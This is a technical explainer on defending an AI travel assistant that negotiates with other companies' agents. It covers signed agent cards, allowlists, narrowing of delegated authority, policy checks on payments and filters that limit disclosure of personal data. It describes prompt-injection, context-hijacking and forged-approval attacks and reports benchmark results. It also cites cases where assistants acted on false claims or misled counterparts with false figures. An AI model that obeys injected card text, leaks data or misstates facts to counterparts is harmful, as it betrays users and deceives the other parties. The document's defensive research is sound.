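Before contacting the company's agent, the assistant fetches its agent card. The current version has 14 fields, eight of them compulsory, according to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026). Several fields, including the name, description and list of skills, contain free text that a model reads when deciding which agent to use. A signature is optional.

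The company first puts the card into a canonical form, with a fixed field order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with its private key. The gateway rebuilds the canonical form and verifies the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed a single character, verification fails. This defeats what Ghumare calls shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send their work.

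The gateway also has to know which public key to use. A signature can come with a web address for fetching the key, so an impostor can make a new key, sign a false card with it and supply that key's address, and the signature will verify. The gateway should therefore take keys from a list its builders configured in advance, and never from an address that arrived with the card.

A valid signature, checked with the right key, proves that the company published the card, but not that the card is true. Lotfi and colleagues point out that every skill on a card is the publisher's own claim. A malicious agent could advertise a skill it doesn't have, receive confidential data for the job and return invented results without breaking any rule of the protocol. The researchers propose that third parties attest to skills, though an attestation would not cover how the agent behaves afterwards.

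Dishonest cards seem to be rare so far, mostly because there are few cards of any kind. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people labelled each card independently and settled their ten disagreements by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency service and contained an instruction to recommend that service first. The labels depend only on the text of the cards, so a benign label doesn't mean the agent behind the card is honest.

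Fixed rules can catch some bad cards, such as those with missing fields, invisible characters or addresses on a private network. Detecting a false or manipulative claim takes a model, and the nine that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of 260 artificial malicious cards. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious, along with 14 harmless ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 45.7% of the harmless ones. A gateway can avoid much of this problem by choosing counterparts from an allowlist and keeping the card's free text away from the assistant.

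### Matching the route against an allowlist

An allowlist settles something that a signature leaves open, which is whether this assistant should be dealing with this company at all. A2A has no standard registry of agents, as Ghumare notes, so someone has to compile the list. A bare domain name makes a weak entry, because it permits any agent of the user's to send the company anything. An entry for the Berlin trip could be much narrower:

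- The caller is the travel assistant, and no other agent that works for the user.
- The destination is the company's exact address, together with its signing key.
- The permitted requests are searching, reserving and cancelling a reservation made on this trip.
- Updates may go only to the gateway's own address.
- Payments may go only to an account that the provider has confirmed with the company.

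The rule about updates is easy to forget. Lotfi and colleagues include unverified update addresses among their 11 weaknesses. If an assistant registered a stranger's address, the company would send news of the booking there. The gateway would not detect those updates because they would go straight from the company to the stranger.

Allowlists fail when a trusted company falls under an attacker's control. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this worse than a malicious newcomer, because the attacker inherits the trust the company had earned. A gateway can limit the damage by holding all of a company's traffic when its key or address changes, until a person confirms the change through another channel. That won't help if the attacker leaves the agent's card unchanged and changes only how the agent behaves.

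Strict lists also exclude agents the user might want to deal with, such as the new booking agent of a family-run hotel in Berlin with a good price. As a compromise, the assistant could ask unlisted agents about prices and availability for given dates, without sharing personal details or making payments, but would need the user's approval for anything more.

### Narrowing authority at each delegation

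During a conversation, agents hand work to one another. The assistant might ask a payments agent to pay the deposit, and the company's agent might pass part of the booking to a hotel's agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a failure in which each agent in the chain has valid credentials, but the final action is no longer tied to what the user authorised. For example, an agent asked only to summarise a document might inherit permission to edit it.

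A user's limits can be lost between agents without any attacker. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of this problem, describes a task in which agents pass on the goal at every handover but weaken the user's limits, then drop them, and finally violate them. For example, "Book a trip for under €2,000 and ask me before paying" could reach the payments agent as "pay for the Berlin trip". Any model that rewrites the request can drop a limit that is stated only in prose.

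OAuth is the usual web standard for granting a program limited access on someone's behalf. It can record which parties have acted for whom, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that it doesn't compute a smaller permission at each handover. A complete record of the chain therefore helps an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the last agent from having as much power as the first.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) sets out a rule that does prevent this. Each grant of authority has a purpose, a set of data labels, a set of operations, a set of permitted destinations and a depth, which is the number of further handovers it allows. An agent may create a child grant only if all of these hold:

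- The child's purpose is the same as the parent's or a narrower part of it.
- The child's labels, operations and destinations are each a subset of the parent's.
- The child's depth is strictly lower than the parent's, so every chain must end.

Suppose an agent is allowed to summarise a confidential contract and send the result to the user or to internal systems. It can give a formatting agent permission to rework the text and send it to the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant before the formatting agent's model has proposed anything. The rule compares only sets and numbers, so neither agent's reasons affect the decision.

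The idea that authority should only shrink when it is delegated comes from capability systems, which Hardy proposed as the solution to the confused deputy problem. Applying it to chains of AI agents is newer, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes it as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a consensus.

The rule is also hard to apply across organisations. Lotfi and colleagues describe a chain in which the user's assistant delegates to a hostile agent, which delegates to another agent that needs a login. The login request travels back up the chain with no record of who made it, so it appears to the user to come from their own assistant. If the user's answer returns by the same route, the hostile agent can keep the login and reuse it.

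A2A's guidance is to send such credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because every agent in the chain can read what passes through it. Ghumare adds that moving a task to the "authorisation required" state doesn't authorise anything, and that a credential for one interruption doesn't cover later messages. A gateway can enforce part of this by holding every authorisation request for the user and blocking passwords in outgoing messages. It can't confirm that the travel company narrows the authority it delegates to a hotel. Lotfi and colleagues want the protocol to carry a signed record of the whole chain, which would help only if every participant enforced it.

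### How AGENTCAP issues and checks capabilities

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built and tested a capability system for agents that use tools. The agent's model can propose any tool call but has no standing permission to make one. It declares a purpose from a fixed list for each call, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed capability token that names the agent, session, action and resource. A separate gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool.

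In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one payment. The agent can get this token only if it already holds one for checking the balance. The engine also refuses the token if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent has read, even when the declared purpose is legitimate.

A token's holder can delegate it to another agent in the same session. The action and resource must stay the same, the number of calls and the lifetime can't increase, and the remaining delegation depth must decrease. This rule is less flexible than the one in *DelegateGuard*, because the delegating agent can't hand over part of an action, but it is easy to verify. The gateway follows the chain from the last agent back to the policy engine and checks every signature and limit.

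Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it on two benchmarks of prompt injection through tools. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office software, and InjecAgent has 1,054. The utility figures below are for agents under attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | Attack success with it | Utility without it | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
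| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

Without attacks, the agents completed between 2.0 and 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks than before. The checks themselves took less than 0.2 milliseconds each.

The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o fall into three groups. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't affect. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, and the rest got a value in through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The last two groups exploited mistakes in the policy, which suggests that the defence depends heavily on the policy's author. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao could see the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks when they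 wrote each AgentDojo policy. They froze the policies before testing, but the author of a real gateway's policy won't know everything users will ask for. Each result also comes from a single run, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence.

The evidence on delegation is much more limited. In small scripted scenarios, the system rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session. The Berlin trip involves delegation between independently run agents, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave to future work.

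A hotel would normally send its bank details in a message, which is untrusted, so the rule on recipients would block an honest payment to the hotel. Adding confirmed accounts to the allowlist solves this for known companies.

The other difficulty is each agent's trust score. It starts at 0.8, falls by 30% after each refused or abnormal call, and rises by 1% of the gap between it and 1 after each normal one. Three refusals bring it to 0.274, low enough to suspend the agent. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so a single refusal would block them until about 79 normal actions had restored the score. A hostile travel agent could perhaps disable an assistant by prompting it to make calls that the engine is bound to refuse.

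### Why a signed approval is not permission

The last check is an independent policy check on the action itself. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this check adds to a signed approval.

Safin and colleagues tested a system of four agents. A Supervisor, which was ordinary code, passed each task to a Researcher that gathered information, a Validator that reviewed the request and an Executor that could change a database of email records. Before acting, the Executor could verify a signed token that was valid for one task and one use, and could look up the action and the data it involved in a separate policy. They ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times with different random seeds.

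In the main attack, the Validator was fully compromised. It approved everything and also held the signing key, so it could produce a genuine token for each approval. With both checks off, every unsafe task reached execution. With both on, none did, although the Validator approved just as many. Safin and colleagues then turned on one check at a time, using a single seed:

| Checks in use | Unsafe tasks that reached execution |
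|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token had no effect here because the attacker could sign. Safin and colleagues write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". Tokens should still stop an attacker who lacks the key, and they prevent an agent from reusing an old approval, but the experiment didn't measure either benefit.

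The 0% shows only that the Executor obeyed the policy, because in the main runs the policy was a copy of the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe. Safin and colleagues repeated the attack with a handwritten list of permitted actions that made no use of the labels, and again no unsafe task got through. But the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the two agreed on all 60. Other people's tasks would probably expose gaps in the list. The more useful finding is that a compromised reviewer can't cause an unsafe action if the final check relies on no unverified information from the reviewer.

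A second attack planted a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. It caused no unsafe actions even with both checks off, because the forgery was so obvious that the Validator treated it as suspicious. However, the Validator also treated safe tasks as suspicious, and blocked 49.1% of them with the checks on.

Safin and colleagues added an Observer, an extra model call that removed claims of prior approval before the Validator read the material. The share of tasks wrongly blocked fell to 7.4%. The Validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the policy check stopped them all. A model can therefore make a system more useful without being its final safeguard. The Observer would probably do worse against subtler forged claims of approval.

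### Messages, authorisation and execution

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three relationships that are easy to confuse. Communication covers which agents can deliver messages to which others. Authorisation covers which groups of signers can approve an action. Execution covers which agents can ask a tool to act, and whether the tool checks the approval first. An agent may be able to relay an approval or call a payment tool without having the right to approve payments itself.

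They tested the last of these with four models, giving each 240 cases in which the claim behind a payment or similar action was false and the proof of approval was invalid. Nemotron 3 Super requested the action anyway in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool's gate carried out none of these requests.

That zero follows from the design, since the gate's code rejects every invalid proof. The experiment also measured the gap between what the models requested and what the gate allowed. In a test that counted only completed payments, all four models would have looked equally safe, but two of them would have been dangerous on any route without a gate. The refusals didn't disrupt the work either. After 257 of them, Zhu and colleagues gave the model the true record, and each time it chose a safe next step.

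Models are also poor at judging how much to rely on an approval. In an earlier experiment with 24 tasks, adding an authenticated approval made Claude Sonnet 5 request the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the underlying claim was false. The increase was about the same when the claim was true, so the approval didn't help the model tell true claims from false ones.

### How many signers an attacker needs

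Zhu and colleagues measure the strength of an approval rule by its authority cut. For an action x, let 𝒬ₓ be the collection of signer groups that can authorise it. The authority cut is the size of the smallest such group:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all Q in 𝒬ₓ

This is the smallest number of signers that an attacker has to control in order to produce a valid proof of a false claim.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each hold a signing key, and a message falsely claims that someone has approved a $100 expense. If the rule lets only Ana approve expenses, the only qualified group is {Ana} and the cut is 1. An attacker who controls Ana's key can sign the claim, and the gate will release the money.

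If the rule requires any two of the three signers, the qualified groups are {Ana, Ben}, {Ana, Chloe} and {Ben, Chloe}, and the cut is 2. An attacker who has Ana's key now also needs Ben's or Chloe's. Signing twice with Ana's key doesn't help because the gate counts each signer once.

An attacker with two keys can get the gate to pay the $100 while the expense is still unapproved. The gate confirms that both signatures are genuine and recent and that they cover this claim, this expense and this payment, but it can't discover that the claim is false because it has no access to the expense records. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this with Llama 4 Maverick. None of the false claims led to an action when the attacker had fewer signers than the cut, and all of them did when the attacker had enough. Two other models failed the entry conditions for that experiment, so it is better read as a check on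 the mechanism than as evidence about how models behave.

Rules with the same cut can carry different risks, because the cut is a count, not a probability. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each signer. If only Ana can approve, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time. If any one of the three can approve, the cut is still 1, but the attacker's chance rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Under the two-of-three rule, the chance falls to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

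These figures depend on the signers being independent, which is doubtful when they are AI agents. Zhu and colleagues assume that nobody shares keys and that honest signers never endorse an unsupported false claim. But a single forged invoice could deceive two agents that run on the same model, giving an attacker both signatures. A person and an agent, or an agent and a fixed rule, make a better pair of signers.

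Requiring more signers can also make a system less useful. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 requested the action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true and the payment should have gone ahead.

### Setting the rules for the Berlin payment

For the Berlin trip, the independent policy check should run where the payment leaves the user's control, and it should use the payment request rather than either agent's description of it. The request contains an amount, a currency and a payee, so the check can compare the payee with the allowlist and the amount with what remains of the €2,000.

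The check has to keep a running total, because three payments of €900 would each fall under a limit of €2,000 but together cost the traveller €2,700. *Bounded Agents* points out that the safety of an action often depends on what the agent has already done, which ordinary access tokens don't reflect. The check should also tie each approval to one offer and let it expire, so that the company can't collect twice on the same approval.

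Rules like these are dependable because the gateway can observe every fact they use. It can't observe whether a room is refundable, so to enforce a rule requiring that, it would have to rely on the travel company's answer. A false answer from an authorised company would pass every check if it were properly signed and sent by an approved route.

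## Limiting what outgoing messages disclose

A message can come from the right assistant, go to an approved company by an approved route, and still contain the traveller's medication list. To prevent that, a gateway has to control the content of messages or the data the assistant uses to write them. There are four main methods:

- Redaction masks text that matches known patterns.
- Relevance filtering passes or blocks each piece of data as a whole.
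- Abstraction passes a less specific version of a detail.
- Information-flow labels record who may read each piece of data, and stay attached as the data moves through a system.

Here is how each might treat some of the user's records when the assistant deals with the travel company. The last column depends on which readers the user has permitted.

| The user's record | Redaction | Relevance filtering | Abstraction | Labels |
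|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home address in Paris | Masked | Passed in full, since the trip starts there | "Paris area" | Blocked |
| Age, 45 | Passed | Passed in full | "Adult" | Passed in full |
| Passport number | Masked | Blocked | Blocked | Passed to the airline only |
| Hospital check-up on the 14th | Passed | Blocked, so the assistant may book over it | "Not available on the 14th" | Blocked |
| Strawberry allergy | Passed | Passed in full | Passed in full | Passed to the company and the hotel |

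### Redaction by pattern

Redaction usually runs on the finished message just before it is sent. Tools such as Microsoft's Presidio use fixed patterns to find items like card numbers and email addresses, and a model to find names and places, then replace each match with a placeholder. Redaction needs no information about the task or the recipient and works even with a sealed assistant, so it is the easiest of the four methods to install.

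Pattern matching misses sensitive information that doesn't fit its patterns. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline in 60 synthetic tasks where a cloud-hosted model planned work on private files. It missed 16.5% of the sensitive items overall, with none missed in the document tasks but 88% in the coding tasks, including passwords written into program code. Conversation is probably even harder to filter, since most of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues detected in AgentLeak were paraphrases. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark of negotiations between agents, GPT-4 fully revealed 11.0% of its private information and partly revealed 48.8% when nobody had told it which items were private.

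Patterns may catch the same details that models already tend to withhold. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) tracked protected values through multi-agent systems. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely forwarded identifiers such as account numbers and birth dates to newly added agents, which had no permission to receive them (0% to 3.7%, depending on the type). But it forwarded internal notes in 36.4% of cases and criminal histories in 63.6%. These results may not hold for other models.

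Redaction also removes data that the recipient should have. To avoid this, Ogundoyin and Ikram built RECONS, which detects protected values and alters only those that the particular recipient is not allowed to have. Their measure of unauthorised disclosure was 96.7% with no protection, 35.5% with Presidio, 28.3% with every detected value redacted, and 29.25% with RECONS. But redacting every detected value preserved only 20.5% of the disclosures that the rules permitted, while RECONS preserved 94.1%.

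Checking the recipient made redaction much less destructive, but it didn't help detect more secrets. In 95.5% of the disclosures that RECONS failed to stop, the detector had missed the value. The test scenarios also supplied the rules about who may receive what, as they did for the interceptor in AgentLeak.

### All-or-nothing filtering in AirGapAgent

A filter that controls what the assistant can read doesn't have to recognise a secret in finished prose. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, built such a filter from two language models, which work as follows:

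1. The user states the task, such as booking a table at a certain restaurant.
2. A minimiser model goes through the user's data field by field and judges whether each one is appropriate to share for that task.
3. A second model talks to the outside party, with access only to the fields that passed.
4. If the outside party asks for anything else, the system puts the request to the user.

The minimiser never receives the outside party's messages. This guards against an attack that Bagdasarian and colleagues call context hijacking, in which the outside party invents circumstances that would make a disclosure reasonable. For example, an attacker who wants medical details might claim to be a doctor. The attacker can still deceive the second model, but that model can disclose only the filtered data.

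Bagdasarian and colleagues tested AirGapAgent with 20 synthetic user profiles of 26 fields each, across eight tasks. On the easier part of this dataset, an ordinary assistant running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the data it should have withheld. A single hijacking question cut that to 45%, whereas AirGapAgent withheld 97% under the same attack. On the full dataset, the ordinary assistant withheld 33% under attack and AirGapAgent withheld 93%. However, AirGapAgent supplied less of the information the tasks required. On the easier data without an attack, it supplied 89%, compared with 99% for the ordinary assistant.

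The minimiser needs a precise description of the task. When it received only a broad area, such as "health" or "recommendations", the share of private fields it withheld fell from 89.6% to 56.9%. In the tests with hijacking attacks, it also consistently made some mistakes, letting through the user's age in half of the cases where age should have stayed private, and exercise habits in 60%. The second model could sometimes infer a missing field from another, such as a name from an email address.

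*AirGapAgent* tested single questions about neatly separated fields, which are easier to handle than a long conversation that draws on emails and calendars. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, sketch an extension called AgentSandbox. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and never talks to outsiders. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent that starts with no personal data and must request each item through a minimiser. The system deletes this agent when the task ends, so an instruction planted by the travel company can't affect the next trip. If a release looks unjustified, the agent can ask the user, though a user who gets many such questions may start approving them without reading them.

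Neither design changes the level of detail. If the traveller's address is relevant, the whole address passes.

### How the Data Abstraction Firewall works

Abdelnabi and colleagues built their Data Abstraction Firewall to control how much detail from the user's records reaches the assistant. When the assistant queries those records, the raw result goes first to a separate language model that has a list of rules for the domain. This model blocks some items, rewrites others and returns the result to the assistant. For a family holiday, it replaces the names, ages and employer of four people with "two adults, two children", and two medical check-ups with two dates when the traveller is unavailable. It removes the emergency contact and passport number.

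The filter screens information before it reaches the assistant, so the assistant can't disclose what the filter removes. A filter on outgoing messages would have to judge text that the company may already have influenced. For example, the company's questions and reasons might persuade the assistant to describe a medical condition indirectly, and the filter might not recognise the description.

For the same reason, the firewall's model receives only the raw data and the rules. It never receives the company's messages, so the company can't argue for an exception. It doesn't receive the assistant's query either, because the company may have prompted the assistant to write it.

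Because of this isolation, the firewall can't respond to a legitimate need that the rules didn't anticipate, for example when an airline requires a passport number to issue the ticket. Someone would have to change the rule or supply the number by another route. The design also assumes that the user's own records are trustworthy. If a hostile company has sent the user an email containing a prompt injection, the firewall's model may read it along with the rest of the mailbox. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave this threat to other defences.

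### Learning the rules from benign and attack conversations

Writing rules for every kind of personal data would take a long time, so Abdelnabi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 derive them from example conversations. For each domain, they used conversations involving two of ConVerse's four fictional users. In some, the external agent was benign and the assistant shared information appropriately. In others, the external agent tried to extract private data or manipulate the assistant. The model read 38 pairs of benign and attack conversations and revised its rules after each pair.

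The model that wrote the rules needed to read both benign and attack conversations. Language models tend to overshare, so a model that read only benign conversations might write rules that permit too much. Reading only attacks would probably lead it to block facts that a booking requires. By comparing the two, it could distinguish what the task needs from what attackers ask for.

The resulting rules were 109 lines long for travel, 54 for insurance and 203 for real estate. The travel rules allow messages to include dietary restrictions and the budget for the current trip, replace ages with age categories, and block spending history, bank details and medical appointments. Each domain has its own list, so an allergy can be disclosed to a travel agent but not to an estate agent.

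These rules also seem to work for users whose conversations did not shape them. With GPT-5 as the assistant and a second filter on incoming messages, privacy attacks on travel planning succeeded 6.4% of the time for the two users whose conversations shaped the rules and 9.1% of the time for two other users. However, all four users are fictional and come from the same benchmark. Abdelnabi and colleagues also warn that example conversations show what people and assistants did, which may differ from what users would want on reflection, and recommend human review.

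### How much the firewall reduced leaks

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran ConVerse's privacy attacks with and without both filters. The second filter, a language converter, turns the company's messages into a fixed set of fields before the assistant reads them.

| Assistant's model | Travel, no filters | Travel, both filters | Average of three domains, no filters | Average of three domains, both filters |
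|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 7.8% | 84.7% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 7.3% | 72.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 8.1% | 37.9% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 9.2% | Not reported | Not reported |

Abstraction accounts for only part of this. For GPT-5 on travel, abstraction alone reduced successful privacy attacks to 29.3%, while language conversion alone reduced them to 20.7%. The margins of error overlap, so it isn't certain which filter is better. Language conversion filters incoming messages, and it protected private data because the permitted fields had no place for many of the company's improper questions, which therefore never reached the assistant. If each filter stopped the same proportion of attacks whether or not the other was running, both together would leave about 7%, close to the 7.8% that Abdelnabi and colleagues measured. This suggests that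 each filter stops many attacks the other misses, and that a builder who installs only the outgoing filter should expect an attack success rate nearer 29% than 8%.

Filtering mostly preserved utility. In the travel domain, GPT-5 completed 95.6% of the required parts of the plan with both filters and 96.6% without them. With abstraction alone it completed 98.8%, perhaps because it had less irrelevant data to read. But averaged over the three domains, protection lowered GPT-5's completion from 96.6% to 91.5%.

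In two of the paper's examples, the assistant misled the other party, which neither score measures. In one, the user paid €95, €45 and €180 a month for three insurance policies, a total of €320. The firewall's model summarised this as a "moderate range" of €100–200, and the assistant gave the insurer that false figure. In the other, a travel agent asked for the traveller's prescriptions before a diving trip. The language converter removed the question, and the assistant then told the agent that the traveller had no medical requirements that would affect the activities, though the traveller took an antidepressant. The benchmark counted both as successes because the assistant disclosed no private details. A fixed check could at least confirm that a range contains the original number, and the assistant should say that it hasn't provided medical information instead of implying that there is none.

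### Abstraction compared with all-or-nothing filtering

Abdelnabi and colleagues also adapted AirGapAgent to ConVerse. Before each conversation, a model judged whether each item in the user's records was relevant to the trip, and the system passed or blocked the whole item. They compared this method with their two filters on the travel attacks for two of the four users, using GPT-5 as the assistant.

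| Data the attacker wanted | AirGapAgent | Both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Related and useful to the task | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| Related but private | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Unrelated | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| All privacy attacks | 67.3% | 5.5% |

The gap overstates the benefit of abstraction itself. The adapted AirGapAgent had no language converter, and the two users' own conversations had shaped the firewall's rules. The relevance filter's task description was also broad, covering activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance, and *AirGapAgent* had found that vague tasks weaken the minimiser. A fairer comparison is probably between 67.3% for AirGapAgent and 29.3% for abstraction alone, which is still a large improvement, although the second figure covers all four users.

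Useful data is the hardest to protect because it can't be withheld entirely. A rule can simply block a passport number, but some information about the traveller's fitness or past claims has to be shared, so the rule must also set the right level of detail, which may differ between providers. An all-or-nothing filter releases an item in full once it judges the item relevant, so an attacker can get all of it by asking.

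Abdelnabi and colleagues read every privacy attack that still succeeded against both filters and found that two patterns explained nearly all of them. In the more common pattern, the assistant shared the right kind of information in too much detail. For example, it disclosed "rock climbing and scuba diving" when the benchmark expected "high-risk adventure activities", or gave an exact sum where a range would have been enough. Some of these cases are debatable, since a company arranging a dive needs to know what the activity is. In the other pattern, a rule permitted a field that sounded general, such as recent insurance claims, but the underlying record contained free text listing particular equipment and amounts. All of these failures came from gaps in the rules, which people can correct once they find them, and none involved the attacker manipulating the firewall.

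### Labels that follow the data

Filtering data before the assistant reads it works badly when the assistant needs a secret for one part of its job. For example, it might have to send the medication list to the user's doctor and then book a hotel without disclosing it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets the assistant use the secret but controls where it can be sent.

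When a tool retrieves a piece of data, FIDES attaches a label, which can list everyone allowed to read it. If the assistant combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose one label allows the user, the travel company and the hotel to read the travel dates, and another allows the user, the hotel and the doctor to read the allergy. A message containing both may go to the hotel, which is on both labels, but not to the travel company. Before any tool sends data, a fixed rule checks that every recipient is on the data's label. Because the check uses only the labels, paraphrasing the data doesn't bypass it.

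FIDES has to assume that a language model's output may contain anything the model has read. Once the assistant has read the medication list, the list's restrictions apply to every later message, so the assistant can no longer write to the travel company at all. FIDES can avoid this by storing restricted data in a variable and giving the assistant only the variable's name. The assistant can then tell the email tool to send the variable's contents to the doctor without reading them.

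If the assistant needs to know something about the hidden data, a separate model with no tools can read it and return an answer of a fixed type. The answer to "Does the traveller need a step-free room?" can be limited to yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information. FIDES records the type of answer on the label, so a policy could let a yes or no reach the travel company while blocking free text from the same medical record.

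The method needs an assistant that can be instrumented, because the labels have to follow data through its internal steps. It also needs labels, which most personal data lacks. Costa and colleagues could treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but a bank statement has no similar list to show whether a travel company may see it. Their experiments used variables only to isolate untrustworthy data, not to hide confidential data, so they provide little evidence of how well hiding secrets this way would work in practice.

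FIDES also allows some leaks by design, because it tracks data that the assistant copies or combines but not what an observer can infer from the assistant's choices. If the assistant checks the medical record and then calls the company's wheelchair-transfer service, the choice of service reveals something about the record even if the request contains nothing from it. The timing and length of messages can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues accept these leaks because blocking every such inference would mean forbidding most outside calls after the assistant had used anything secret. The labels also have no force outside the user's system, since the travel company has no obligation to keep them attached.

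### How permitted details identify a person

All four methods can let through a series of messages that are harmless individually but revealing together. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this compositional leakage. Suppose the travel company knows the traveller comes from a region of 2,000,000 people and learns four more facts over several turns. The percentages in this example are invented.

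| What the company learns | Share of people with this trait | People who still match |
|---|---|---|
| Home region | – | 2,000,000 |
| Travels with two children | 20% | 400,000 |
| Has a relative who uses a wheelchair | 2% | 8,000 |
| Has a strawberry allergy | 1% | 80 |
| Is a trained diver | 5% | 4 |

None of these facts is a name or a number, and each could help with planning a holiday, but together they match only about four people. This estimate assumes that the traits are independent. More people will match if those with one trait are more likely to have the others, and fewer if they are less likely to.

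Yu and colleagues measured a similar effect with files instead of people. Their system, PlanTwin, gives a cloud-hosted model only abstract descriptions of a user's files, such as "code file" and "authentication module". An adversary with background knowledge tried to match a description to the right file among 15 candidates. Random guessing succeeded 6.6% of the time. The adversary succeeded 33.5% of the time using the file's type, 78.6% using its type and purpose, and 94.1% using every field. With 30 candidates, the adversary still identified the right file from the full description more than 88% of the time.

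Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their firewall doesn't calculate what a combination of fields reveals, and they offer three partial answers. The firewall's model could in principle account for combinations, for example by making a rare allergy vaguer when the traveller's region is small. Abstraction also makes each disclosed field less precise than an all-or-nothing filter would, and the language converter's fixed fields limit what a company can ask for.

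The first answer would require changing the design, because the firewall's model processes each retrieval separately and keeps no record of what it released earlier. The second holds only if both methods disclose the same fields. Abstraction may release a vague version of something that a relevance filter would have blocked, and those vague facts also accumulate.

Accumulation may matter less than this suggests. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for cases where someone could reconstruct a withheld value from messages that didn't state it, including by combining information from two channels or two agents. They found none in 179,098 cases and pairs. Disclosure also came early, much as in ConVerse. Of 311 first disclosures in conversations of up to 20 turns, 188 happened between the first and third turns.

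But the experiment tracked one protected value per scenario, so it couldn't measure how several permitted facts together identify a person. It also covered only single conversations, whereas *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) followed agents through repeated sessions. Without filters, agents with no memory of earlier sessions could leak more at first, but agents with persistent memory overtook them by about session 35 and ended with more leakage. Filters reduced the final amount of leakage.

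### Disclosure budgets

A disclosure budget limits the total that a gateway reveals, so a message that is acceptable on its own can still be rejected if earlier messages revealed too much. One way to set the budget is in bits. A trait shared by a fraction p of people counts as log₂(1/p) bits, so rarer traits use more of the budget. The four traits above count as 2.3, 5.6, 6.6 and 4.3 bits, or 18.9 in total. Singling out one person among 2,000,000 takes 20.9 bits. The remaining 2 bits correspond to the four people who still match.

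Suppose the user wants at least 1,000 people to match what the company learns. The budget is log₂(2,000,000 / 1,000), or about 11 bits. The children and the wheelchair together reveal 8 bits, so the gateway can disclose both. Adding the strawberry allergy would bring the total to 14.6 bits, which is over the budget. If 15% of people have some dietary requirement, disclosing only "has a dietary requirement" reveals 2.7 bits and leaves 1,200 people who match. After that, the gateway would have to withhold the diving qualification or ask the user.

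Real traits are rarely independent, and a gateway would seldom know how common each one is. Yu and colleagues use a simpler version in PlanTwin that assigns fixed costs by judgement. Revealing a file's general type costs 0.5, its purpose costs 2, and a link to another file costs 3, because relationships are highly identifying. Each file o has a running total B(o) and a limit τ(o). The gateway permits a disclosure of cost Δ only if

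B(o) + Δ ≤ τ(o)

Repeating a fact doesn't use up any of the budget. Yu and colleagues don't claim that the budgets mathematically guarantee privacy. They ran the file-matching experiment without the budgets, so it shows why a limit might help but doesn't measure how much this one helps.

When the budgets' totals carried over through a sequence of 58 tasks, the average quality of the plans barely changed, from 0.773 to 0.767 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the budgets ran out in all ten types of task, and plan quality for coding, which returned to the same files repeatedly, fell from 0.753 to 0.520. In a separate test, cutting the limits to a quarter of their normal size reduced average quality from 0.801 to 0.513. A regular traveller could face the same problem, since a budget that never resets would eventually prevent the assistant from booking anything.

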